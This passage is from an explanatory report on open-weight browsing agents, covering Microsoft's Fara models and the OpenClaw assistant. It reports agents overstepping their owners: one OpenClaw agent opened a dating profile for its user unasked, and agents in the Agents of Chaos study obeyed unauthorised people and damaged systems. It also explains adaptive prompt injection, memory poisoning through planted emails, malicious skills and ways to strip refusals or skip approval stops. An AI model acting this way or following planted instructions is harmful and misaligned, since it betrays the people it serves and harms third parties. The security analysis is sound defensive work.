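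When Chen and colleagues showed agents these injections unchanged, the attacks succeeded in 0.49 to 4.00 percent of tasks, depending on the model. They then tested an adaptive attack, in which a program examined what the agent had done after each failed injection, rewrote the injection and tried again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The success rate rose to 30.66 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23 percent for GPT-5.5, and between 78.81 and 95.41 percent for the other five models.

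These higher figures count a task as hijacked if any attempt worked, so they do not mean that a single malicious page hijacks most agents. They reasonably indicate what a determined attacker could do with enough practice. The low figures better describe the risk from attacks already circulating on the web. Even a 1 percent rate could produce many victims, because one comment on a popular page can reach thousands of agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the two named here, and those may resist hijacking better.

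### What training and system design have achieved

Training has greatly reduced the success of some attacks. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's results from a browser test in which the attacker gets several tries at each scenario. Attacks succeeded in 49.36 percent of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29 percent with its successor, Sonnet 4.6. The two versions may differ in other ways, but training most likely caused most of this improvement.

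The newer Sonnet 5 nevertheless followed injected instructions in almost a third of Chen and colleagues' adaptive tests. The figures from the two tests suggest that training has worked much better against familiar attacks than against an attacker who keeps adapting. They do not show that the models became worse, because the tests used different attacks. Chen and colleagues also found that some models could recognise an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while doing a task.

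Developers can add a filter that checks each page before the agent reads it. Chen and colleagues trained a small one on their paired pages. Calculated from their published accuracy, its detection rate was between 92 and 98 percent for injected pages in text form, and its false alarm rate was between 1.35 and 7.40 percent for clean ones. If false alarms are independent, an agent that opens ten clean pages per task would trigger at least one in 13 to 54 percent of tasks. Users might well switch off a filter that interrupted them that often.

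Filters and similar defences do much worse when the attacker knows how they work. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences for agents that, like Browser Use, receive a numbered list of page elements. The defences included filters, checks on proposed actions and warnings in the prompt. The attackers knew each defence's prompts and rules, as they would if its developer had published the code, and their adaptive attacks succeeded in an average of 91.99 percent of cases. This is the best evidence for keeping defences secret, though it does not show how much lower the rate would be if attackers had to discover the rules by trial.

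A more thorough redesign keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. Mudryi and colleagues cite a system in which an executor reads raw web content but the planner never does. It reduced successful injections to zero on its benchmarks. This separation is harder to apply to browsing, where the next step often depends on the page's content. As a compromise, Shapira and colleagues propose a second model that checks the proposed action against the user's request, with no other input. The judge in Magentic-UI also reads the task history, which can contain the attacker's text.

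Design can also limit what a hijacked agent can do, as Magentic-UI's sandbox did in some of its 24 test scenarios. Such limits could prevent the five harms in Shapira and colleagues' list that need logins, files or browser permissions, although models would still follow injections just as often. Browser Use now starts a remote browser by default, but a developer can change one setting to connect it to the user's open Chrome window, with all its logins. The library can still restrict which sites the agent visits, but Browser Use calls this "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox", because the Python the model writes can make its own network connections. It advises developers to run untrusted tasks in a container or virtual machine, which they must set up themselves.

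## Fara, a browsing model that runs without a hosted provider

OpenAgents, Magentic-UI and Browser Use are open scaffolds, but the tests described so far ran them on models hosted by companies such as OpenAI. Those companies could refuse harmful requests, monitor for abuse and close accounts.

Nobody can do any of this when the model runs on the user's own computer. In November 2025, Microsoft Research published the weights of Fara-7B, a small model for operating a browser, under the MIT licence. Combined with an open scaffold, it makes a complete browsing agent that never contacts a model company. The only remaining safeguards are those in the scaffold's code and those Microsoft trained into the model, and the user has copies of both the code and the model.

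### Training one model to imitate a team

Fara-7B has 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Microsoft made it by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that reads images and text. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fara-7B* that the model receives the user's request, its own earlier reasoning and actions, and the three latest screenshots. It returns brief reasoning and one action, such as typing a date or clicking at specific screen coordinates. Like Operator's model, Fara has to locate buttons in the screenshots.

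A model needs many examples to learn this, and recording people at work is slow and expensive. The team generated the examples with an extended version of Magentic-One:

1. Language models wrote tasks based on real web pages. About two thirds of the tasks came from an agent exploring randomly chosen sites.
2. The Orchestrator and WebSurfer attempted each task on the live web.
3. Three automated judges checked whether the actions matched the request, how much of the task was complete, and whether the screenshots supported the answer.

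This produced 145,603 records judged successful, at roughly a dollar per record, with about a million steps in total. The team replaced WebSurfer's numbered elements with screen coordinates and trained Fara to predict the reasoning and action at each step. One small model learned to do work that had taken several large ones. The judges' verdicts matched human ones only 83.3 percent of the time and had a false positive rate of 16.7 percent, so Fara probably also learned from some failed attempts.

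### Critical points

Magentic-UI's action guard is separate code, but Microsoft trained Fara itself to behave similarly, so the behaviour comes with the weights whatever scaffold the user chooses. The model should stop at critical points, which are steps that need the user's permission. These include using personal or payment details in a transaction, sending a message on the user's behalf, and doing anything hard to reverse. For the airport shuttle, Fara-7B should find the seat and stop before paying.

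During data generation, the Orchestrator checked for a critical point at every step. When it found one, the software disabled all of WebSurfer's actions except stopping. WebSurfer then explained why it could not continue, and Fara learned from both the stops and the explanations. Awadallah and colleagues believe that this helps Fara recognise critical points in unfamiliar situations. But the training data included no behaviour beyond these points, so they warn that Fara-7B may act unexpectedly there.

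The test of Fara-7B's stops used 23 tasks on copies of popular websites, where mistakes could do no harm. The model stopped in time in 19 of them. In two of the other four, it only marked an email as read. In another, it liked a post, as the user had asked, and in the last it published a post without confirmation. With so few tasks, the result is compatible with a true success rate from 61 to 95 percent.

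### Refusal tests

Microsoft also trained Fara-7B to refuse harmful requests. The team tested this on AgentHarm-Chat, an existing set of such requests, and on WebTailBench-Refusals, its own set of 111 tasks. These tasks cover seven categories, including illegal activities, deception and harassment. One is a request for instructions for hacking a neighbour's wifi.

| Model | Weights | Refused, AgentHarm-Chat | Refused, Microsoft's 111 tasks |
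|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | Open | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | Closed | 84.6% | 69.3% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Open | 3.8% | 17.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Open | 3.8% | 5.4% |

Fara-7B therefore failed to refuse about 20 of the 111 tasks. Microsoft had trained it on similar tasks, and Awadallah and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an advantage on their test. The AgentHarm-Chat result is better evidence that the refusals extend to requests written by someone else.

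The successor models, called Fara1.5, refused all 111, but they had been trained on variants of the same tasks. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fara-1.5* that a language model rewrote each harmful task in the benchmark with new wording and context, and Fara1.5 learned to refuse the variants. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the models would refuse other harmful requests. The team also ran an internal test with direct harmful requests and prompt injections. They report that Fara1.5 did better than Fara-7B on the direct requests, but give no figures.

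### Whether the safeguards survive further training

Anyone with the weights can train Fara further, and the licence allows it. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well its refusals or stops persist after that training.

Research on other models suggests that further training can weaken refusals even if nobody intends it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments that trained seven chat models further on harmless data. Some runs used Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, and LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small number of added parameters. Refusals weakened in all 21 of these runs, and the share of harmful requests that the models carried out rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Training all of the parameters weakened refusals more. Training on data for a specific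 kind of task, such as school mathematics, mostly changed refusal rates by no more than a few percentage points.

Browsing records are closer to task data than to general instructions, so a company that trained Fara on its own booking system might not weaken the refusals much. The stops seem more vulnerable, because if the agent in the company's records pays without asking, Fara will probably learn to do the same. These are guesses from research on chat models, but they would be easy to test on Fara because its weights are public.

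Someone who wants to remove the refusals would choose training data for that purpose, which should work better than harmless data. Safety and instruction-following examples together made up 0.1 percent of Fara1.5's training mixture. If so few examples were enough to teach the model refusals beyond those of its base model, a small number might also be enough to undo them.

Developers can try to restore refusals lost in fine-tuning through the prompt. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested this on web agents by placing five harmful and five harmless example instructions before the user's request and telling the agent to exit if a task was harmful. This may help a developer who weakened the refusals by accident, but anyone running the model locally can delete the examples.

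### From stopping to asking

Fara-7B stopped before any purchase or form submission, which was safe but inconvenient. Fara1.5, which comes in versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, pauses for the user's approval and then completes the task.

To train Fara to send messages and make bookings, Microsoft needed examples of agents doing so, but collecting them on live sites would have been irresponsible. It instead built six working imitations of services such as email, a calendar and a marketplace, and reset their databases after each attempt. On new tasks in these environments, Fara-7B had an average success rate of 18.8 percent and Fara1.5-9B 71.8 percent.

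Fara1.5's behaviour at a critical point depends on whether the user has authorised the irreversible action, described the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. If a traveller asks only for "a shuttle to the airport", the model should ask which one, request a name and email address, and get approval before paying. If the traveller gives all the details and says the agent may pay, it should pay without asking. Microsoft rejected training records in which the agent crossed a critical point without approval. Awadallah and colleagues report that Fara1.5 stops about as reliably as Fara-7B did, but again they give no figure.

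A fraudster therefore doesn't need to retrain the model to get past the critical points, since giving permission in the first message is enough. A scaffold can also answer the model's questions automatically. Microsoft's test software did this during benchmarks because no user was present, but its fixed reply told the model not to cross a critical point. Someone else could replace that reply with an approval. Like the action guard, critical points protect users from the agent's mistakes but do little to stop a user from harming others.

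The rules for critical points also appear in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold sends to the model. Microsoft's model card for the smallest version, *Fara1.5-4B*, advises developers to copy this prompt word for word, but they are free to change it.

### Two months between announcement and weights

Microsoft announced Fara1.5 on 21 May 2026 in Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* (2026), and the model card gives that day as the release date. At that point, outsiders could use the models only through Microsoft's cloud service, Foundry, according to a Microsoft Research post copied by the aggregator traeai. The technical report followed in June and described the weights as released under the MIT licence.

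The public could not download the Fara1.5 weights until July. On 22 July, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues added a note to *Fara1.5*, their web article about the models, that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. On its *Fara1.5-27B* (2026) page, the hosting company Featherless gives the publication date as 17 July, which may be when Microsoft created the entry. Microsoft has not explained the delay of about two months.

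A delay like this can help safety because the publisher can look for problems before permanently giving up control. Within two days of Microsoft opening the weights, a user had posted compressed copies (bartowski's *Fara1.5-9B-GGUF*), so deleting the originals would not have recalled the model. But Microsoft has not said that it used the two months to look for abuse, and it has published no findings from that period. Outside researchers could not examine the model during those months, even though Microsoft was already describing it as open.

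### How close Fara is to closed agents

Online-Mind2Web is a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. The scores in this table come from several organisations, so small differences mean little.

| Agent | Weights | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | Closed service | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4, tested by OpenAI | Closed | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Microsoft | Closed | 83.4% |
| Fara1.5-27B | Open | 72.3% |
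| Fara1.5-9B | Open | 63.4% |
| OpenAI's Operator | Closed | 58.3% |
| Fara1.5-4B | Open | 57.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Open | 48.6% |
| Fara-7B | Open | 34.1% |

The first two scores come from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* ranking, which Browser Use's hosted service still led in late July 2026. Steel.dev warns that its scores come from different judges. GPT-5.4 scored almost ten points lower when Microsoft tested it with its own scaffold and the benchmark's official judge. GPT-5's scores varied even more, from 42.33 percent on Princeton HAL's *SeeAct* page to 57.7 percent in Microsoft's tests.

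The fairest comparison is between GPT-5.4 and Fara1.5-27B, the two agents that Microsoft tested in the same way. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the gap has probably grown. Fara1.5-27B scored highest among the open models in Microsoft's comparison, but Microsoft left out the largest general-purpose open-weight models, some of which may do better.

Microsoft claims in its announcement that Fara1.5-27B scores more than 90 percent on this benchmark. The technical report's figure of 72.3 percent is more credible because it averages three runs, has a stated margin of error of 3.8 points, and matches the model card.

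Automated judges can also score agents too highly. Fara-7B scored 73.5 percent on WebVoyager with the benchmark's official judge, but 62 percent with human evaluators working for the browser company Browserbase. Fara1.5-27B still needs supervision, since it reached the correct final result in only 40.2 percent of tasks on Microsoft's harder WebTailBench, even with an automated judge.

The comparison with Operator may matter most for the question of release. Eighteen months after OpenAI launched Operator, anyone could download a model that scored higher on this benchmark and run it without OpenAI's controls.

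### Magentic-UI with small models

Microsoft rebuilt Magentic-UI around its small models in 2026 and named the new version MagenticLite. MagenticBrain, a model with 14 billion parameters, plans the work, writes code and passes browser tasks to Fara1.5. MagenticBrain plans one step at a time instead of writing a complete plan at the start. Small models lose track of long records sooner than large ones, so the scaffold summarises earlier steps and shows each model only what it needs.

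The new version can also combine the web with the user's files, for example by filling in an online expense form from receipts on the computer. This makes isolation more important, because a malicious page could contain instructions for the agent to upload a private document. The older version's Docker containers shared the core of the host's operating system. MagenticLite uses Quicksand, an open-source sandbox that runs the browser and code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine still has to break out of it to reach the real computer.

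According to the project's instructions, the agent cannot reach the rest of the machine without the user's permission. The application also pauses for approval at critical points, in the browser and when running code. But a sandbox cannot protect a file once the user has shared it with an agent that has internet access.

Microsoft's *Quicksand* page describes a feature for saving a snapshot of a virtual machine. A laboratory could use a snapshot to start every participant with the same files, browser settings and half-finished task.

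Users can run Fara without MagenticLite, which the model card recommends as the safest option. According to the card, developers who use the model directly are responsible for the sandbox, the list of approved sites, monitoring and a way to pause. A hosted service would operate these controls for them.

### Privacy, cost and a version that stays available

A browsing agent's screenshots can show emails, bank balances and medical appointments. The scaffold sends them to another company if the model is hosted, but they can stay on the user's computer if the model runs locally. Websites can still record what the agent does on them. Keeping the screenshots local could make it much easier for a university to approve a study in which people use an agent for their own errands.

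Until 22 July, however, people who wanted to run MagenticLite on the models Microsoft had designed for it had to use Microsoft's cloud. Many users may still lack the necessary hardware. At the usual two bytes per parameter, MagenticBrain and Fara1.5-9B together need about 46 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Microsoft lists only workstation and data-centre processors as tested, even for the 4-billion-parameter model. Microsoft offered a compressed Fara-7B for some Windows computers, and the compressed copies of Fara1.5-9B need much less memory, but compression can change how a model behaves. Users can also rent the model from a company like Featherless, which would receive their screenshots.

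Awadallah and colleagues estimated that Fara-7B cost 2.5 cents per task on WebVoyager, compared with about 32 cents for an agent using GPT-5. Per successful task, Fara cost about a tenth as much as the GPT-5 agent on WebVoyager and a little under a fifth as much on the harder WebTailBench. These estimates use market prices for hosted models, so they don't include the price of a suitable computer. A laboratory that already has one can afford a study with thousands of runs.

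Local weights also give researchers a version that no company can withdraw halfway through a study. Researchers can experiment on the model itself, whereas with a hosted model they can usually change only the instructions. For example, a team could train two copies of Fara that differ only in how readily they pause for approval, then compare how many mistakes people catch with each.

### Who can still intervene

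Websites can still block a local agent, and Microsoft's experience suggests that this is a real obstacle. While generating data for Fara-7B, the team completed and verified only 9 percent of its single-item shopping tasks and 3 percent of its flight tasks. The rates rose to 35 and 11 percent after it switched to Browserbase, which manages browser sessions and reduces blocking. Someone who runs Fara at scale may need a similar service, though websites differ greatly in how well they detect automated visitors. The service's provider could refuse a customer or close an account, but it would see only the browsing, not the instructions behind it.

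Fara-7B probably added little to the risk of misuse. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was already available with open weights, scored nearly as well on Online-Mind2Web, at 31.3 percent, and refused almost nothing, so a person looking for a compliant local agent had no reason to prefer Fara-7B. The case for publishing Fara1.5 is less clear. Fara1.5-9B scored almost 15 points higher than the best earlier open model of similar size in Microsoft's comparison, and Microsoft had trained it to complete the bookings and messages that Fara-7B avoided. These abilities make it more useful to both ordinary people and fraudsters, and Microsoft has published no estimate of how much it helps fraudsters.

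## OpenClaw, an open agent adopted by the general public

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram, Signal and Discord. It can run commands, change files, operate a browser and use connected email, calendar and other accounts. Microsoft published Magentic-UI and Fara mainly for researchers and developers, but OpenClaw also attracted freelancers, small businesses and people with little technical knowledge. Its first year is therefore the best evidence so far of what happens when the general public adopts an open agent.

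### From Warelay to a foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, under the MIT licence. It grew out of an assistant called Clawd, which he had named after Anthropic's chatbot Claude. By January 2026 the project was called Clawdbot. Anthropic made a trademark complaint, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January. Three days later he changed the name to OpenClaw because Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

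On 2 March 2026, 98 days after its publication, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub. Browser Use took two years to get half as many stars. Much of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January. Freelancers and small businesses also used OpenClaw to find customers, and the Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing its own desktop version internally.

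On 14 February, Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI and plans for a non-profit foundation to look after the project. *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post Steinberger wrote for OpenClaw after the end of April, describes who now keeps the project running. Two people make the releases. Most of the other maintainers have day jobs, though Tencent has added some who work on OpenClaw full-time. Nvidia has contributed engineering time, and OpenAI provides access to its models and employs Steinberger to run a team called Claw Labs.

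OpenAgents had nobody to maintain it once its academic builders moved on to other work. OpenClaw has avoided that problem because it is popular, but it now depends on companies that sell their own products. Steinberger writes that OpenAI has made commitments to help keep OpenClaw open and independent, but he doesn't say what they are.

### From a text message to an action

The central program is called the Gateway. It runs constantly in the background and handles routing, authentication and the record of each conversation, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. Suppose the traveller from the earlier examples sends a Telegram message asking for a seat on Friday's 8:15 shuttle:

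1. The Gateway receives the message, checks that the sender may use the agent and finds the conversation it belongs to.
2. The agent passes the request to a language model, along with anything useful from its long-term memory and a list of tools.
3. The model chooses a tool, and OpenClaw runs it, for example to check the calendar or open the shuttle company's site.
4. The result goes back to the model, and the loop continues until the model writes a reply, which appears in Telegram.

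Users choose which model OpenClaw runs on. Many connect one hosted by Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, so that provider's refusals and monitoring apply. Others run a small model on their own machine.

OpenClaw's chat window makes the agent easy to use but hard to supervise. Someone who reads its reply on a phone usually sees none of the clicks that led to it. Magentic-UI, by contrast, shows the browser beside the conversation, so a user can see a wrong click.

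A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches the agent a task. The folder contains a text file, SKILL.md, that explains in ordinary language when and how to use certain tools. A skill for the shuttle company might tell the agent which page to open and how to read the timetable. Some skills come with OpenClaw, and users can download others from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. If two skills conflict, the one in the agent's own workspace takes precedence over one installed with the program. This makes an agent easy to customise, but it could also let a hijacked agent replace a trusted skill by writing a new file.

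Unless the user changes the settings, few barriers separate the agent from the rest of the computer. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that the sandbox is off by default and that tools then run directly on the user's machine. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026) summarises a later test in which a user found a mode labelled "Default (Full Access)" in the interface. In this mode, the agent could run commands without asking for approval.

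### Open gateways and dishonest skills

The Gateway normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Some users open it to the internet without proper authentication, because they want to reach their assistant from elsewhere or have installed it on a rented server. Any stranger who finds it can then give the agent orders. The stranger doesn't need to hack the user's email or calendar, because the agent is already logged in to those accounts.

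Faults in the software could also expose users. *15 OpenClaw Security Flaws Disclosed* (Pandagle, 2026) reported on 17 February that researchers had found one critical, nine high-severity and five moderate flaws. They affected the checks that decide who may interact with an agent, including those in the code that connects OpenClaw to chat services. AISLE, a security company that calls itself the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures, argues that people trust such systems far more than the scrutiny so far justifies. AISLE sells such scrutiny, but the number of flaws found since then supports its argument.

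Malicious skills can reach a user's machine without an open Gateway because the user installs them. In January, Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data to an outsider and injected instructions without the user's knowledge. They criticised the marketplace for inadequate vetting. In February, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to scan the skills on ClawHub, but malicious skills still got through. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more, including two that installed programs for stealing information from Macs.

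Skills are difficult to screen because the harmful part may be an instruction written in plain English. A scanner can recognise known malware, but an instruction to "send the weekly report to this address" is harmless or malicious depending on whose address it is. The security company Trail of Bits reports that it bypassed ClawHub's malicious-skill detector, Cisco's scanner and three others.

The detector also flags harmless skills. Steinberger writes that the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month. Around 460 of these were appeals from authors whose skills the detector had wrongly marked as suspicious. Making the detector stricter would burden honest authors further, while an attacker could keep rewording a skill until it passed.

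### Instructions that wait in memory

OpenClaw reads emails, web pages and messages from strangers, so it is vulnerable to the same prompt injection that security researchers used to hijack browsing agents in 2025. Its long-term memory also makes a new kind of attack possible. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes attacks in which the agent stores planted text and acts on it much later.

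For example, an attacker could send an email mentioning that the traveller's employer has a new address for expense claims. The agent saves this as a useful fact. Two weeks later, the traveller asks for help with a claim, and the agent sends the receipts to the attacker. An attacker could also split an instruction across several messages, none of which looks suspicious alone. A filter that checked each message on arrival would have little to detect, and a user who read the trace on the day of the theft would see the agent relying on its own notes.

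Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, describes a mechanism here but doesn't give a rate of successful attacks. The mechanism is credible. A user can recover from an ordinary injection by closing the page and starting again, but after this kind the user has to find and delete the planted memory, which may look like any other note.

### An unrequested dating profile

Some problems with OpenClaw involved no attacker. In February 2026, the Taipei Times reported on Jack Luo, a computer science student who had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connected it to platforms for agents. He later discovered that the agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for their owners, and was screening potential partners. Luo had not explicitly told it to do this, and he said the profile did not describe him authentically.

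The agent had a vague request and wide access, and it did not have to check before opening an account in someone's name. An action guard like Magentic-UI's would probably have asked for approval first. But Luo wanted to see what the agent would do by itself, and a user who wants that may well turn approvals off.

The news agency AFP examined prominent MoltMatch profiles and found at least one that used photographs of a Malaysian model without consent. Sandboxes and approval screens would not have helped the person photographed, who had never installed the agent, because they protect the person running it.

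### Several people with one agent

In February, the study *Agents of Chaos* attracted attention for its long list of failures. Twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking six OpenClaw agents. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the failures included agents obeying people who had no authority over them, disclosing sensitive data, damaging systems and accepting false identities.

Steinberger objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and broad access to the command line, disabled the guardrails, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He is partly right, because disabling guardrails makes failures more likely, and the researchers now acknowledge in the paper that they did this. But ordinary users also get no sandbox unless they turn it on, as the project's documentation confirms. If the label in the later user's test is accurate,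 they also get broad access to the command line. The researchers therefore overstated the danger of a standard installation, but by less than Steinberger suggests.

Steinberger also replied that the researchers used OpenClaw for something it was never built to do. The design assumes one trusted person per agent. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent shares its powers, and that people who don't trust each other need separate Gateways, ideally on separate computers. A teenage cousin in a family group chat can therefore have the agent do anything it can do for its owner. By default, the agent's tools can also reach other conversations on the same Gateway.

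The rule is clear in the documentation, but people naturally add a helpful assistant to a group chat. One maintainer, known as Shadow, warned on the chat service Discord that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for people who could not understand how to run a command line. Hundreds of thousands of people had shown an interest by then, and the warning would have reached only some of them. CertiK, another security company, compares looking after such an agent to managing an employee with privileged access, and advises non-technical users to wait for a more mature version.

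### China's restrictions and subsidies for the same software

In March 2026, Chinese authorities responded to these risks by moving to stop government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers. They were concerned that agents might leak or delete data without authorisation, and about energy use.

Local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw. Programmers adapted it to DeepSeek's models and to Chinese messaging apps, and investors looked for companies that might profit from what they called the "lobster trade", after the project's mascot.

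The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because a bank's computers hold other people's money and records, while a start-up experimenting with a new agent mostly risks its own. China's restrictions did not apply to the code itself. No government could have recalled it from tens of thousands of forks, but an employer can ban a program from its machines and check whether staff comply.

### Repairing the software in public

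OpenClaw's popularity brought it an extraordinary amount of attention from security researchers. GitHub recorded 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day. Steinberger gives the outcomes:

| Reports | Total | Published as real flaws | Closed as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated critical | 109 | 14 | 95 (87%) |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 | 651 (54%) |
| All reports | 1,309 | 535 | 746 (57%) |

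The middle row is calculated from the other two. The remaining 28 reports were in neither category.

These figures support both sides of the old argument about open code. Outsiders helped the project identify 535 flaws in under four months, far more than anyone reported in Browser Use. But the maintainers had to read 746 reports that produced nothing useful, and the most alarming reports were the least reliable. Steinberger says the process broke down when 15 reports were arriving a day, and blames a security industry that rewards people more for announcing flaws than for fixing them. In January, the project behind curl, a widely used open-source tool, had stopped paying for bug reports because of a similar flood.

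The project sorts security reports using a policy, written by its maintainers, that defines what the software should prevent. "Invalid" therefore partly means that a report falls outside what the maintainers promise. Steinberger mocks reports that say only that "plugins execute code" or that a dangerous optional mode is dangerous. A programmer would agree that these describe normal behaviour, but for a freelancer who has just installed a stranger's skill, its ability to run any code is the main danger, and closing the report does not reduce it.

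The project fixed faults in authentication, sandboxing and approvals, and moved functions out of the core program into plugins so that a compromised component would have fewer ways to reach users. Automated tests now run agents through whole tasks whenever someone proposes a change. Steinberger admits that some of this work took features away from ordinary users to protect against threats that mostly affect groups and companies.

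### Permissions lost between steps

Later in 2026, Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw's code as part of Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. AI tools searched the code for flaws, and human experts reviewed the results. In the programme's first week, its engineers filed 51 issues and 64 proposed fixes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

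The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own announcement, reports that version 2.0 fixes all the actionable ones, as does a long-term support release for people who stay on the older version.

OpenClaw repeatedly showed the same fault, in which it checked a person's permissions at the start of a request but lost them as the work passed from one step to the next. For example, in a small company that shares an agent, an office assistant might be allowed to read the director's calendar but not to send email as the director. The assistant asks the agent to rearrange Friday's meeting, and the first step correctly allows the agent to read the calendar. The agent then hands part of the job to a second agent. If the handover omits the assistant's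 limits, the second agent works with its own, wider permissions and may email everyone in the director's name.

Every check in this example passed, because the first agent had permission to delegate and the second had permission to send email. But nobody checked on whose behalf the email was being sent. Agents are especially prone to this mistake because they break requests into many steps, some of which may run hours later.

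Trail of Bits found three related problems:

- The software sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule attached to one name might not apply under another.
- It sometimes checked one resource and then acted on a different one. Browser Use's faulty website check had a similar result.
- A long-running task could continue with access that its owner had withdrawn. The remedy is to check permissions again at each step.

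The audit's fixes matter most to companies that give colleagues different roles. Even for these companies, OpenClaw describes the roles as guardrails for people who work together, and it tells anyone hosting separate organisations to run a separate Gateway for each. An agent's only user has no colleagues whose access needs limiting. That person's largest risk is still that the agent reads a stranger's instruction while it has access to the whole computer, and the fixes do little to reduce that risk.

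### Version 2.0 and its defaults

The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. The team aimed to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026). The release also added shared sessions, in which several people work with an agent.

Brandon Vigliarolo, who reviewed the release for The Register, criticized its security. The sandbox was still not on by default. The store for secrets, such as passwords and API keys (which programs use as passwords), did not encrypt its contents on disk. Shared sessions had controls but no security boundaries at the network or file-system level. Vigliarolo concluded that the release made OpenClaw accessible to more people without "bringing security by default along with that accessibility".

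The criticism of the sandbox is fair, although the project had practical reasons to leave it off. OpenClaw's standard sandbox needs Docker, which many home users don't have. By default, commands run in the sandbox have no network connection and no access to the agent's normal workspace. These limits make the assistant safer but prevent it from doing most of what people installed it to do. Users would have to grant access piece by piece, and some would give up or grant everything.

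The settings already include a compromise called "non-main". It leaves the owner's private chat unsandboxed but isolates group chats and channels, where other people can give the agent instructions. If it had been the default, it would have protected users from some of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*, with little inconvenience to someone who uses the agent alone. It would not stop a prompt injection that arrives through the owner's email.

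ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a second test by the user who had found the "Default (Full Access)" label. The test suggests that little had changed by version 2026.9.3. The agent read, altered and deleted files outside its assigned workspace, though it refused to create a new file there. OpenClaw's built-in security check did warn that the sandbox was off while web access was on. This is one person's experiment on one computer, but it agrees with the documentation, which describes the workspace as the place where the agent starts and where nothing confines it without a sandbox.

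An attacker gains more from a successful attack when secrets are unencrypted. An information stealer of the kind found on ClawHub in June could copy the keys, and the attacker could use them elsewhere even after the user had removed the skill. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that OpenClaw rejects configuration files that every account on the computer can read. That check keeps out other people with accounts on the same machine, but malware usually runs under the owner's account. Users can avoid the problem by keeping credentials in a password manager such as 1Password and storing only a reference to them, as OpenClaw's *Secrets management* explains, but beginners are the least likely to do so.

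NanoClaw, an alternative aimed at companies, runs its agents in containers by default, so each agent can reach only what its owner has made available inside its container. In OpenClaw, the sandbox is optional and covers the tools but not the Gateway. VentureBeat judged that NanoClaw had a smaller attack surface, meaning fewer places where an attacker could get in, and that its design "makes isolation more fundamental".

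A container protects the computer better than it protects accounts. If the owner gives a NanoClaw agent access to an email account, an attacker who hijacks the agent can still send email from it. A fair comparison would test OpenClaw and NanoClaw against the same injections and malicious skills, with the access that real users give them. NanoClaw would probably be much better at preventing file theft but only slightly better at preventing the misuse of logins.

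### What researchers could learn from Moltbook

OpenClaw also let researchers observe a very large number of agents, belonging to many different people, on a single site called Moltbook. They could not have built such a setting in a laboratory. Moltbook looks like the discussion site Reddit, with communities, comments and votes, but only agents are supposed to post. Its public pages quickly became a popular source of data.

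*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days and found little that resembled conversation. Only 3.3 percent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 percent on sites for people. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) similarly likens the site to a collection of blogs, where many agents post and few respond to one another.

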